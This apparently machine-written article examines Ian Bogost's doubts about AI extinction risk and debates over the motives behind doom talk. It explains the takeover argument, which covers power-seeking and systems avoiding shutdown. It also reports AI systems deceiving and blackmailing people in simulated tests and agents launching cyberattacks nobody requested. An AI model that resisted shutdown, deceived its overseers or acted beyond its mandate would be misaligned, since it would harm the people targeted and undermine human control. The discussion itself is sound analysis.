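# Ian Bogost on AI doom and claims of existential risk

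## Who Bogost is and the claim he doubts

Ian Bogost is an American media scholar, game designer and magazine writer who doubts that we can learn much about artificial intelligence (AI) from warnings about it destroying humanity. The warnings concern existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They used to come mostly from philosophers, researchers and a few billionaires, but since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have also made them. Here, "doom talk" means all such public claims, regardless of who makes them or why.

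Bogost gives three reasons for his doubts about AI doom, in essays that are mostly about other subjects. He argues that doom talk serves the people who voice it, that stories of machine takeover rest on a narrow idea of intelligence modeled on humans, and that the changes worth worrying about are ordinary and already here. The third argument takes up far more of his writing than the other two.

### A critic who builds things

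Bogost came to computers through the humanities. His website lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy and comparative literature from the University of Southern California, and a master's and a doctorate in comparative literature from UCLA. He worked in the technology industry, in advertising and in Hollywood before becoming a professor. He spent almost twenty years at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with posts in liberal arts, computing, design and business. He now teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, where he belongs to the film, computer science and art faculties and helps run the university's work on AI and design. He knows how people make software, though this background does not make him a machine-learning researcher.

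Through his studio, Persuasive Games, Bogost designed games about airport security, consumer debt, pandemic flu and the oil industry. In his book of the same name, he says that a game can make an argument through its rules. In his airport game, the player is a screener who must confiscate whatever the rules forbid, while the rules keep changing. The player learns what is wrong with the system by operating it.

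*Cow Clicker*, from July 2010, is the best-known case. Facebook was then full of games that rewarded people for logging in, pestering their friends and paying to skip a wait. Bogost built a game that consisted only of these mechanics. The player clicked a picture of a cow, waited six hours and clicked again. Friends could add their cows to the player's pasture, which earned everyone more clicks, and players could spend a currency called "Mooney" on fancier cows or a shorter wait. He meant it as satire for a seminar at New York University, but it became a success, and many people played it in earnest. His way of criticising technology was unusual because he used the same mechanics he was mocking and looked at what they got people to do all day, regardless of what their makers had promised.

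In *Alien Phenomenology* (2012), Bogost treats ordinary objects as aliens. He reduces the idea to two principles in *Understanding the “Experience” of Objects*, that everything is alien to everything else and that nobody can verify what a thing's experience is like, only speculate about it. Design Observer's *Secret Lives Of Things* (2012) notes that the book starts with the rumour of flying-saucer wreckage at Roswell, then claims that the alien already surrounds us. Anyone who thinks this way about objects will be suspicious of a story in which a machine has a bigger version of a human mind.

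Since 2013 he has also written for *The Atlantic*, on subjects from social media to suburbs to soft drinks. His latest book, *The Small Stuff*, came out in July 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, he complains in it that people have lost everyday contact with physical things, such as paper tickets and stick shifts, as technology has "dematerialized" society. But on the podcast *Intelligent Machines* in April 2026, the host Leo Laporte introduced him as "a fan of AI" who thinks friction is what matters in life (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 867 transcript*, 2026).

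### The extinction argument

AI safety advocates are people who hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and who work on, or campaign for, ways to prevent it. They disagree a great deal about the odds. The argument most of them share goes like this:

1. AI systems may become far more capable than people. The usual end point is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task.
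2. The goals of such systems may not match ours.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain power, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost anything.
4. People could then lose control for good, and their survival would depend on whether it happened to fit the system's goals.

The first step, building artificial general intelligence, is close to a business plan. Arc puts the money behind it at hundreds of billions of dollars and defines the goal as a computer system at least as good as any human at most economically valuable tasks. Advocates of the further claim, that superintelligence could follow, point out that AI research is itself an economically valuable task, so systems good at it could help build better successors, and that nothing obvious limits those systems to human ability.

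The second step relies on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A swindler, for example, may understand exactly what a victim values without sharing those values, and use that understanding to empty the victim's bank account. Some philosophers object that a mind with enough insight would see what is good and act on it. Bostrom could let them reserve the word "intelligence" for minds with such insight and his argument would lose very little, because the danger requires only skill at planning.

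The thesis is only that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, however unlikely. To argue that one is likely, advocates point to the way developers make modern AI. Developers adjust a very large network until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing a goal into the program. Many different goals could produce the same good scores, and which of them the system ends up with may show only later, in situations that training never covered. Much of the dispute about step two is over how often training would produce the wrong goal and how serious the error would be.

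Step three rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable system would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off under very different goals. Bostrom's list of these shared sub-goals also includes better technology, greater intelligence and preserving the system's current goals. A toy calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a system can end up in any of *n* final situations, and shutdown leads to exactly one of them. If its goal is chosen at random, so that each situation is equally likely to be the best one under that goal, shutdown is best with probability 1/*n* and staying on is best with probability 1 − 1/*n*. With a hundred situations, staying on is better under about 99 in every 100 goals, even if nobody gave the system a survival instinct.

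Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorem is about how many possible goals would lead an ideal planner to seek power, but training does not produce ideal planners or pick goals at random. A system that answers one question and stops may also have no long-range plan that extra resources would help. Advocates reply that companies want agents that can carry out long projects on their own, and the argument fits those agents much better.

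The usual illustration is the paper-clip maximiser, which Fortune (2023) calls a famous scenario. Somebody gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The system can make more clips if it has more metal and factories and if nobody switches it off, so the plan that scores best is to take the metal and stop any human who would interfere. The system needs neither hatred nor consciousness to do this. The example is deliberately silly because if such a harmless goal can lead to disaster, developers cannot make a system safe just by leaving out wicked goals.

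The words "for good" in step four make the risk existential. People normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. A system that could out-plan its operators, copy itself and foresee their attempts to correct it might leave them no chance to fix it. This step depends as much on facts about the world as on facts about AI, such as how quickly a system could turn cleverness into physical power and whether institutions or other AI systems could restrain it in time.

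Since the steps form a chain, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 41 per cent for the whole chain. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent. Joseph Carlsmith did this more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), using six premises, and got roughly 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10. By mid-2023, Fortune reported, executives and safety researchers were sharing such estimates under the name "P(doom)". The numbers are less comparable than they look, because Fortune defines P(doom) as the probability of a "large-scale catastrophe", which could fall far short of extinction.

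### Two public versions of the claim

The best-known short version of the claim appeared on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whom journalists often call "godfathers" of AI. Meta's leaders did not sign.

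People who disagree about AI risk could all sign a sentence that short. It contains no mechanism, probability or policy, so signing it does not commit anyone to the four steps. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then explained, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he does not believe AI threatens human extinction. He took the text to mean that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him. The statement is good evidence that worry about AI had become respectable among the people building it, but we can infer little from it about what exactly each of them was worried about.

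In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explicitly claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had been pessimistic for some time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with his post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Jon Bateman, interviewing Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, summarized the book's proposed remedy as a quick and binding international freeze on most advanced AI research.

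A critic of "doom" has to say which of these two versions they are disputing, because each calls for a different answer. The book's argument works only if every step is close to certain, so one well-founded doubt seriously weakens it. The statement requires only a risk large enough to deserve attention, so a sceptic who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent could still accept it.

### Where Bogost touches the subject

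Bogost has mentioned AI catastrophe directly in two short essays. Several other pieces bear on the subject without discussing it. The main texts, in order, are these:

- January 2015, mentions catastrophe: Bogost (2015), in *What If Thinking Machines Are Already All Around Us?*, on the picture of intelligence behind fears of a "robot or computer apocalypse".
- February 2017, bears on it only: "Why Nothing Works Anymore", in *The Atlantic*. Shelley (2017), in *Technology and the fragility of human dignity*, takes its conclusion to be that people may end up working for their machines.
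- March 2017, bears on it only: "'Artificial Intelligence' Has Become Meaningless", in *The Atlantic*, on overuse of the term.
- July 2017, mentions catastrophe: *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), an *Atlantic* essay that Nextgov reprinted, on what two executives stood to gain from their quarrel over AI.
- Late 2017, bears on it only: a talk at Harvard. O'Malley, in *A Pessimist’s Guide to the Future of Technology*, records him asking what happens once everybody has adopted a new technology.
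- December 2022, bears on it only: "ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think", in *The Atlantic*, on the chatbot that OpenAI had just released. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.
- May 2023, bears on it only: "The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin", in *The Atlantic*, on students, professors and cheating.
- July 2026, bears on it only: *The Small Stuff*, and a talk in New York that Fetty (2026), in *Focusing on “the Experience of Doing Things”*, reports, on how to break what Bogost calls the "efficiency loop".
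- August 2026, bears on it only: Bogost (2026), in *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?*, on whether AI could help people look away from their screens.

Both direct mentions are replies to other people. The 2015 essay answered a question that the website Edge put to a large group of thinkers, and the editor's preamble, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), had already mentioned "existential risks". Bostrom and Yudkowsky also contributed. The 2017 essay responded to a public dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Bogost does not go through the four steps or give a probability in either essay. He comes closest in the second, where he writes "Even if the threat of a robot apocalypse is unlikely", but he does not argue the point there.

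Searches found no comment by Bogost on the 2023 statement, P(doom) or Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He may still have made one, since he gave several interviews in 2026, including a second appearance on *Intelligent Machines* in July. Both of his direct statements date from more than five years before ChatGPT, and any further view attributed to him on the present debate is inference.

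## The argument that doom talk serves those who voice it

Bogost's fullest comment on AI catastrophe concerns a quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In July 2017 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US governors that nobody would know how to react to AI "until people see robots going down the street killing people", and he asked for regulation before that happened. Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" in a live video. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". In the essay that Nextgov reprinted, Bogost says he thinks each man was looking after his public image, and through it his company, rather than debating ideas.

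### Two executives and their brands

Bogost begins with the term "artificial intelligence". That March, in "'Artificial Intelligence' Has Become Meaningless", he had complained that people stretch it to cover ordinary software. Speakers can give such a loose term whatever meaning they like, and science fiction has taught audiences to expect either paradise or ruin. He compares the term with "climate change", which the Republican pollster Frank Luntz recommended to the George W. Bush administration because it sounded milder than "global warming".

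When powerful people bring up AI, Bogost writes, it "serves a perlocutionary function: as personal branding". The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "perlocutionary" for the effects people bring about by saying something, as opposed to the content of what they say. If someone shouts that the ice is thin and this scares a skater off the pond, the scare is a perlocutionary effect. Bogost is concerned with how an executive's talk about AI affects what investors, policymakers and the public think of the executive.

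Musk's image is that of Tony Stark, the industrialist who becomes Iron Man in the Marvel comics. After PayPal made Musk rich, he went into rockets, electric cars, solar panels and tunnels. Bogost takes from the statistician Mark Palko the point that Musk has a material interest in maintaining the Stark persona, because his futuristic talk supports the value of his ventures. A threat from intelligent machines suits that persona well. If machines might take away humanity's power over its surroundings, somebody will have to build industrial defences, and Musk is known for large industrial projects. So he has reason to call for drastic contingency plans even if a robot apocalypse is unlikely, which Bogost assumes without argument.

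Zuckerberg's company deals in text, pictures and video, and it needs billions of people to feel at ease with computers. His big purchases (Instagram, WhatsApp and the headset maker Oculus) all gave him more places to put words and images. He had shown off Jarvis, an AI he made for his house, and been mocked for it. Facebook had also just played what Bogost calls a "hardly benign" part in the 2016 election. If Zuckerberg admitted that AI might be dangerous, he would be suggesting that computers themselves are risky, which could drive away users and advertisers. He therefore profits from optimism about AI, as Musk does from pessimism. If anything, Bogost prefers Musk. He finds it "hard not to root for Musk's materialism" at a time when almost everything arrives on a flat screen.

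Bogost's account of Zuckerberg is more convincing than his account of Musk, because he never names a Musk product that would protect anybody from AI. Metz (2018) reports a better example in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. At a private conference in January 2017, somebody asked Musk how people could live alongside superintelligence. He answered that we needed a direct connection between our brains and our machines, and a few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million in backing, to build one. Musk had also helped to found OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of creating superintelligence safely. Bogost's essay mentions brain implants only in passing and doesn't mention OpenAI.

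Metz also tells a story that doesn't fit the branding account well. In November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his house, where Facebook executives and researchers tried to talk him out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI lab. Musk was speaking in private, and the press didn't report the dinner until 2018. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers for Tesla's self-driving cars. People can sincerely believe things that are also good for business, so the dinner doesn't refute Bogost's claim about brands, but it is evidence against his stronger claim that such men "aren't really talking about AI".

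### How much a motive can show

Even if Bogost is right about both motives, we would still not know whether AI is dangerous. Someone who sells life jackets can be right that the ice is thin. The seller's motive affects only how much we learn from the warning. A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose we put the chance of a danger at 10 per cent before anyone speaks, and that a disinterested expert would warn us 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After that expert's warning, we should put the chance at 40 per cent. Now suppose the warning comes instead from a salesman who profits from fear, and who would warn us 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 70 per cent if it were not. His warning should move us only from 10 per cent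 to about 11. A motive can shrink the effect of testimony almost to nothing, but it gives us no reason to go below our starting estimate, so anyone who wants to say that an AI catastrophe is unlikely needs a separate argument.

Bogost's even-handedness matters because readers who dismiss Musk's warnings on the grounds that he profits from alarm must also dismiss Zuckerberg's reassurance, since he profits from calm. They then have to judge the arguments themselves, such as the claim that most goals would lead a capable system to seek power. Anybody can check those arguments without trusting the person who offers them. Bogost's argument therefore weakens a document like the 2023 extinction statement most, because it relied on the names of its signers, and does much less damage to a book-length case like the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

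Musk's later career mostly supports Bogost. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in the same year he founded xAI, which builds them. Perhaps he never took the danger seriously. Or perhaps he thought, as Tony Stark would, that somebody would build superintelligence anyway and that it had better be him. Founding xAI is consistent with either explanation. But his tone has changed along with his business. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one). In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

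### From two men to a whole industry

Other writers have since made bolder versions of the argument, two of them in *The Atlantic*, where readers could easily mistake them for Bogost's. The science writer Adam Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book there in 2025 under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf calls the review scathing in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Becker's main claim, as quoted by Russell P. Johnson in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, is that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy us "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve all our problems. Becker thinks most technologists who invoke the apocalypse are "grifters", and that the sincere ones also help the industry by making its product sound all-powerful.

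The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say more about motive in their book *The AI Con*, where they write, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." They allow that some signers of public statements on AI risk are truly worried. For others, they write, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and so to attract money, either for companies such as Musk's and Sam Altman's or for research centres such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Malo Bourgon runs.

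Bender and Hanna's argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* relies on a premise that Bogost's 2017 argument doesn't need, that large language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason". If so, anyone who warns that such a system could overpower us must be fooled or selling something. The premise has become harder to defend. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that by August 2025 a reasoning model from Google DeepMind had scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, complains that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020.

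Wong's article, the other *Atlantic* piece, takes a position in between. He agrees that executives who voiced alarm were doing "perversely excellent marketing", by telling customers that the company was building a god, and good lobbying, by telling governments that only the company could control it. He adds that once the shock of ChatGPT wore off, the same executives started saying that Chinese AI was a bigger threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for going faster. That shift strongly supports Bogost's case, because the executives' message changed with their interests. But Wong is still worried, and he thinks the doomers have become harder to dismiss, partly because models in simulated tests have deceived and blackmailed people.

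Becker's "useful idiots" help a cause without meaning to, so his claim about them concerns the effects of doom talk rather than the motives behind it, and we can check it. Amazon's Super Bowl advertisement for its Alexa+ assistant supports the claim. In it, Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, so somebody at Amazon thought that killer AI sells. But doom talk has also brought the industry political trouble, which counts against the claim. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

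### People who warn at a cost

The argument from motive does not explain people like Coxon well, because quitting is an unlikely way to promote an employer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg does not say how much pay or equity they gave up, so we cannot tell how large the sacrifice was.

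A defender of Bogost could answer that they gained an audience. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar one, and attention is valuable even to someone without a company to promote. But an argument that broad applies to everyone who speaks in public, including critics of AI with books to sell, so it gives us no reason to trust one side less than the other.

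Some people have also spoken out without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. One can read the estimate as a boast about the product, but the remark about control is very hard to read that way. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is weaker evidence, although 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing the whole field, so signing did not commit anyone's employer to falling behind a rival.

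In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball responds to the evidence that people who voice doom are sincere. Writing in October 2026, he argues that the technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions lie beyond ordinary understanding, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". That may well be true of some of them. But if the speakers believe what they say, their self-interest explains much less, and Ball has to show that the belief is mistaken, which would require him to discuss AI systems themselves.

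### What Anthropic's warnings cost it

Bogost's argument suggests a test, though he has not himself applied it to the events of late 2026. If warnings are branding, the speaker should lose little by making them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is the obvious company to test, because no other large AI company has talked as much about the danger of its own work.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that AI companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also noted that such advocacy gets Anthropic "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", the last meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. On 30 November he published a second part with specific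 measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

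The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who favour a pause, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) reckoned that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 kilometres an hour.

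These figures concern the benefit to the world, and a measure that does very little for the world can still be expensive for the company. Investors do not seem to have found this one expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 11.4 per cent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026). One day's trading in a share less than two weeks old is weak evidence, and Amodei had proposed federal legislation in the same essay, so nobody can say what investors were responding to. Still, the rise makes it harder to cite the delay as proof of a painful sacrifice.

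Amodei openly acknowledges that a reputation for caution is useful. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, so that those companies will copy them. This is branding in Bogost's sense, and Amodei defends it as a way to raise standards across the industry. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

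A harsh attack on Anthropic's branding has come largely from people who share its fears about AI. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build what it warns about. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The new statement's signers include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to go faster, and sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

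Soares evidently sees no conflict between believing in the danger and believing that a company is trading on it. His signature counts against Becker's view that he is one of the industry's useful idiots, because he was attacking the company with the industry's most valuable safety brand just before its share sale. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

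## The argument that takeover stories misunderstand machines

The motives of people who warn about AI don't show what a machine could do. Showing that requires an argument about machines, and Bogost comes closest to making one in a short essay he wrote for Edge in January 2015. He argues that when people imagine and fear a thinking machine, they are mostly picturing themselves.

### Aliens, toasters and the Terminator

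Bogost begins with SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whose researchers scan the sky for radio waves and other radiation from distant civilisations. The method makes sense only if aliens build transmitters. Bogost thinks the researchers have learned from science fiction to expect aliens that are more or less animals with spaceships.

Critics of SETI call this assumption "uniformitarian", a word from geology. Bogost uses it for the belief that the same conditions and laws hold everywhere, so that intelligence on another planet would be like ours "but smarter, of course". He prefers the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's suggestion that we might not recognise an alien intelligence as intelligence. He also borrows an idea from Doris and David Jonas, who wrote that creatures with different senses look at reality through different "slits". For example, a dog can tell from the smell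 of a lamp post who walked past that morning, which its owner can't do.

Bogost argues that the dream of thinking machines is the dream of intelligent aliens moved from outer space to the laboratory, and that AI researchers make the same uniformitarian mistake. He writes that "perhaps the best evidence" for this is in our fictional doomsdays. In stories like *The Terminator*, *Berserker* and *The Matrix*, a machine surpasses humans at their own kind of intelligence and decides that its best option is to destroy and replace them. In the version he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, people submit willingly at the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes or merges with human intelligence, because they hope to become immortal. Bogost finds all this so human-centred that he is surprised nobody has abandoned it out of boredom.

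Bogost proposes that we stop asking whether machines can think, assume that they all do something like thinking, and try to describe it. He says most AI advocates are emergentists, who hold that a mind appears once brain cells or computer parts come together in the right way. Panpsychists hold that minds are everywhere. Bogost has some sympathy with panpsychism, but he worries that "mind" still means something like a human or animal mind. So he settles on panexperientialism, the view that everything has something like experience, however different from ours. A toaster, for example, would register heat and bread in its own way, without humanlike thoughts. In his piece on the experience of objects, Bogost says that understanding such things takes poetry as well as science and philosophy.

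He also has a practical reason for the exercise. If we want to know what it would be like to have machines as neighbours, companions or even citizens, we could start by paying attention to the toasters, garage doors and cars we already live with.

### "Just software"

Two years later, in the March 2017 essay *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*, which Nextgov reprinted, Bogost looked at what companies were selling as AI. Simple typos could fool Perspective, a Google-funded system for spotting toxic comments. A "Tennis Club AI" was a better line sensor. Facebook had announced an AI to detect suicidal posts, which Bogost found was a pattern-matching filter that flagged posts for human staff. Some commentators credited Twitter with a smarter AI after the company added what he took to be a few clauses to its database queries. Meanwhile, the economist Michael McDonough had found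 a sharp rise in mentions of "artificial intelligence" on companies' earnings calls.

Bogost asked Charles Isbell, an AI researcher and colleague at Georgia Tech, what "artificial intelligence" should mean. Isbell first answered, "Making computers act like they do in the movies." He then said that an AI system must learn over time as its environment changes, and that what it learns must be interesting enough that people need some effort to learn it too. A robot that assembles cars does not qualify, because it only repeats programmed movements.

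The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, in *The "Artificial Intelligence" Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*, replied that calling the term meaningless because some AI systems work badly is like calling the word "painting" meaningless because there are bad paintings. He also argued that Bogost can dismiss a product for using a mere filter only if he already knows roughly which techniques count as AI, which implies that the term means something. Even the "off-the-shelf" computer vision in the tennis sensor came out of 60 years of AI research. Davies also objected to Isbell's second condition, since people learn to see, move and speak without much effort, and AI researchers have always worked on all three. The fluent conversation that later made ChatGPT famous would hardly count as AI under that condition.

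Davies thinks the real confusion comes from using "AI" for both a field's techniques and "general AI", a single system that can do nearly every kind of thinking a human can. Bogost doesn't separate them. The extinction argument is about general AI, and a disappointing tennis sensor is not evidence about whether anyone can build it.

The 2017 essay is also in tension with the one for Edge. Bogost had complained in the Edge essay that people take the human mind as the measure of intelligence, but in 2017 he dismissed products because they "aren't sentient, self-aware, volitional, or even surprising". His opening lines partly excuse this, because they describe science fiction, in which machines earn the name AI by becoming sentient, or at least self-aware. But he goes on to hold real products to that standard, and at the end he finds merit in keeping AI's "science-fictional orthodoxy" exalted,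 because it would remind people that today's computers are "nothing special". He also doesn't apply the standard strictly, since he allows that self-driving cars might deserve the name even though nobody thinks they are sentient.

The essays are compatible if we read the first as a claim about minds and the second as a complaint about a word. Bogost can believe that a toaster has some kind of experience and still object when a company uses the glamour of *Star Trek*'s android to sell a filter. In both essays he also denies that AI is a special kind of machine, though he does so in 2015 by giving the toaster more credit and in 2017 by giving AI less. But if all machines do something akin to thinking, he can't easily call any of them "just software".

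### The chatbot as a toy

Chatbots made it much more tempting to see a person in the machine. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person, and Google put him on leave. Bogost's essay on the affair for *The Atlantic*, *Google’s ‘Sentient’ Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future*, has the subtitle "The next generation of AI will put the pathetic fallacy on steroids." (The pathetic fallacy is the habit of reading human feelings into things, as when a poet calls the sea angry.) The Convivial Society's *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Allures of Digital Re-enchantment* quotes a passage in which Bogost wrote that people are "remarkably adept" at "ascribing human intention to nonhuman things". They can do this with frightening chatbots as well as charming ones, so a chatbot's threats don't prove malice any more than its friendly talk proves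 that it has a soul.

Bogost (2022) published *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* a week after ChatGPT came out that November. ChatGPT wrote the essay's opening, in which a self-described critic of technology complains that ChatGPT "lacks the ability to truly understand" human language. Bogost then admits to "passing off an AI copy as one's own". A post on the blog Pixel Envy, *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All*, says ChatGPT wrote the first three paragraphs, which had made the blogger worry that Bogost was losing his edge. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, which is about the death of the author, the philosopher David Gunkel quotes the opening three times as Bogost's own view and groups him with Emily Bender among critics who think language models only shuffle words.

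Writing in his own voice, Bogost was more interested in what ChatGPT is good for. He argued that whether prose convinces people depends on where they read it, and that text that startles them when it comes from a chatbot seems "just terrible" in a magazine. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* gives the essay's subtitle as "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". A year later, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) was still repeating Bogost's remark that language models are "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones". An epistemological instrument, such as a thermometer, gives its user knowledge, while an aesthetic instrument is for making things. Bogost compared the language model to a "weird, unholy synthesizer" on which people can play almost all the text there is.

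In April 2024 he followed this with "AI Has Lost Its Magic", also in *The Atlantic*, where he took AI's fading novelty as a sign that it was settling into ordinary life. By August 2026 he had moved somewhat from describing AI as a toy towards treating it as a tool, suggesting that it could help people look away from their screens. At the New York talk that Fetty reports, he said that a language model's output is still a "take on the world", even though the model is probabilistic. His host, Nick Dirks, raised superintelligence and asked whether machines will "take over from humans". In Fetty's account, Bogost responded with remarks about reality and representation, and asked "Will the AI take over?" only later, while discussing pop music.

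### Which fears the objection reaches

The extinction argument requires less of a machine than the Edge essay supposes. Great skill and a mismatched goal are enough, as with the paper-clip maximiser, even if the machine has nothing like a human mind. Panexperientialism therefore makes no difference to the danger. If everything has experience, toasters do too, but they pose little danger because they can't do very much.

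Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis separates a system's capability from its goals, also warns against assuming that other minds resemble ours. His 2012 paper pictures human minds as a small cluster in the space of all possible minds. This is very close to Bogost's complaint about uniformitarian thinking, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. If machine minds can be very unlike ours, we have no reason to expect them to care about what we care about. Rescher's suggestion makes the problem worse, since people who can't recognise an intelligence will have trouble noticing what it is doing.

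Bogost's objection does work against several popular fears. One is that a computer will "wake up" and turn on its makers, which assumes that consciousness brings ambition. Another is that a clever machine would want to rule or take revenge because a clever human in its position might. The objection also somewhat weakens the idea that superintelligence is the next rung on a ladder with mice at the bottom and humans near the top. If there are many kinds of intelligence, as the Jonases' slits imply, machines may not acquire all the skills bundled into "nearly every mental task" together. Safety advocates can answer that a system brilliant at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it lacked other human skills.

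The films are poor evidence for what AI researchers believe, because a film needs a villain the audience can follow. Takeover stories also don't fit Bogost's description very well. The Berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's stories destroy life because their long-dead builders designed them to, and the machines in *The Matrix* keep people alive as a source of power. In *Terminator 2*, the computer Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off. This resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to avoid shutdown, although the film also makes Skynet self-aware for drama.

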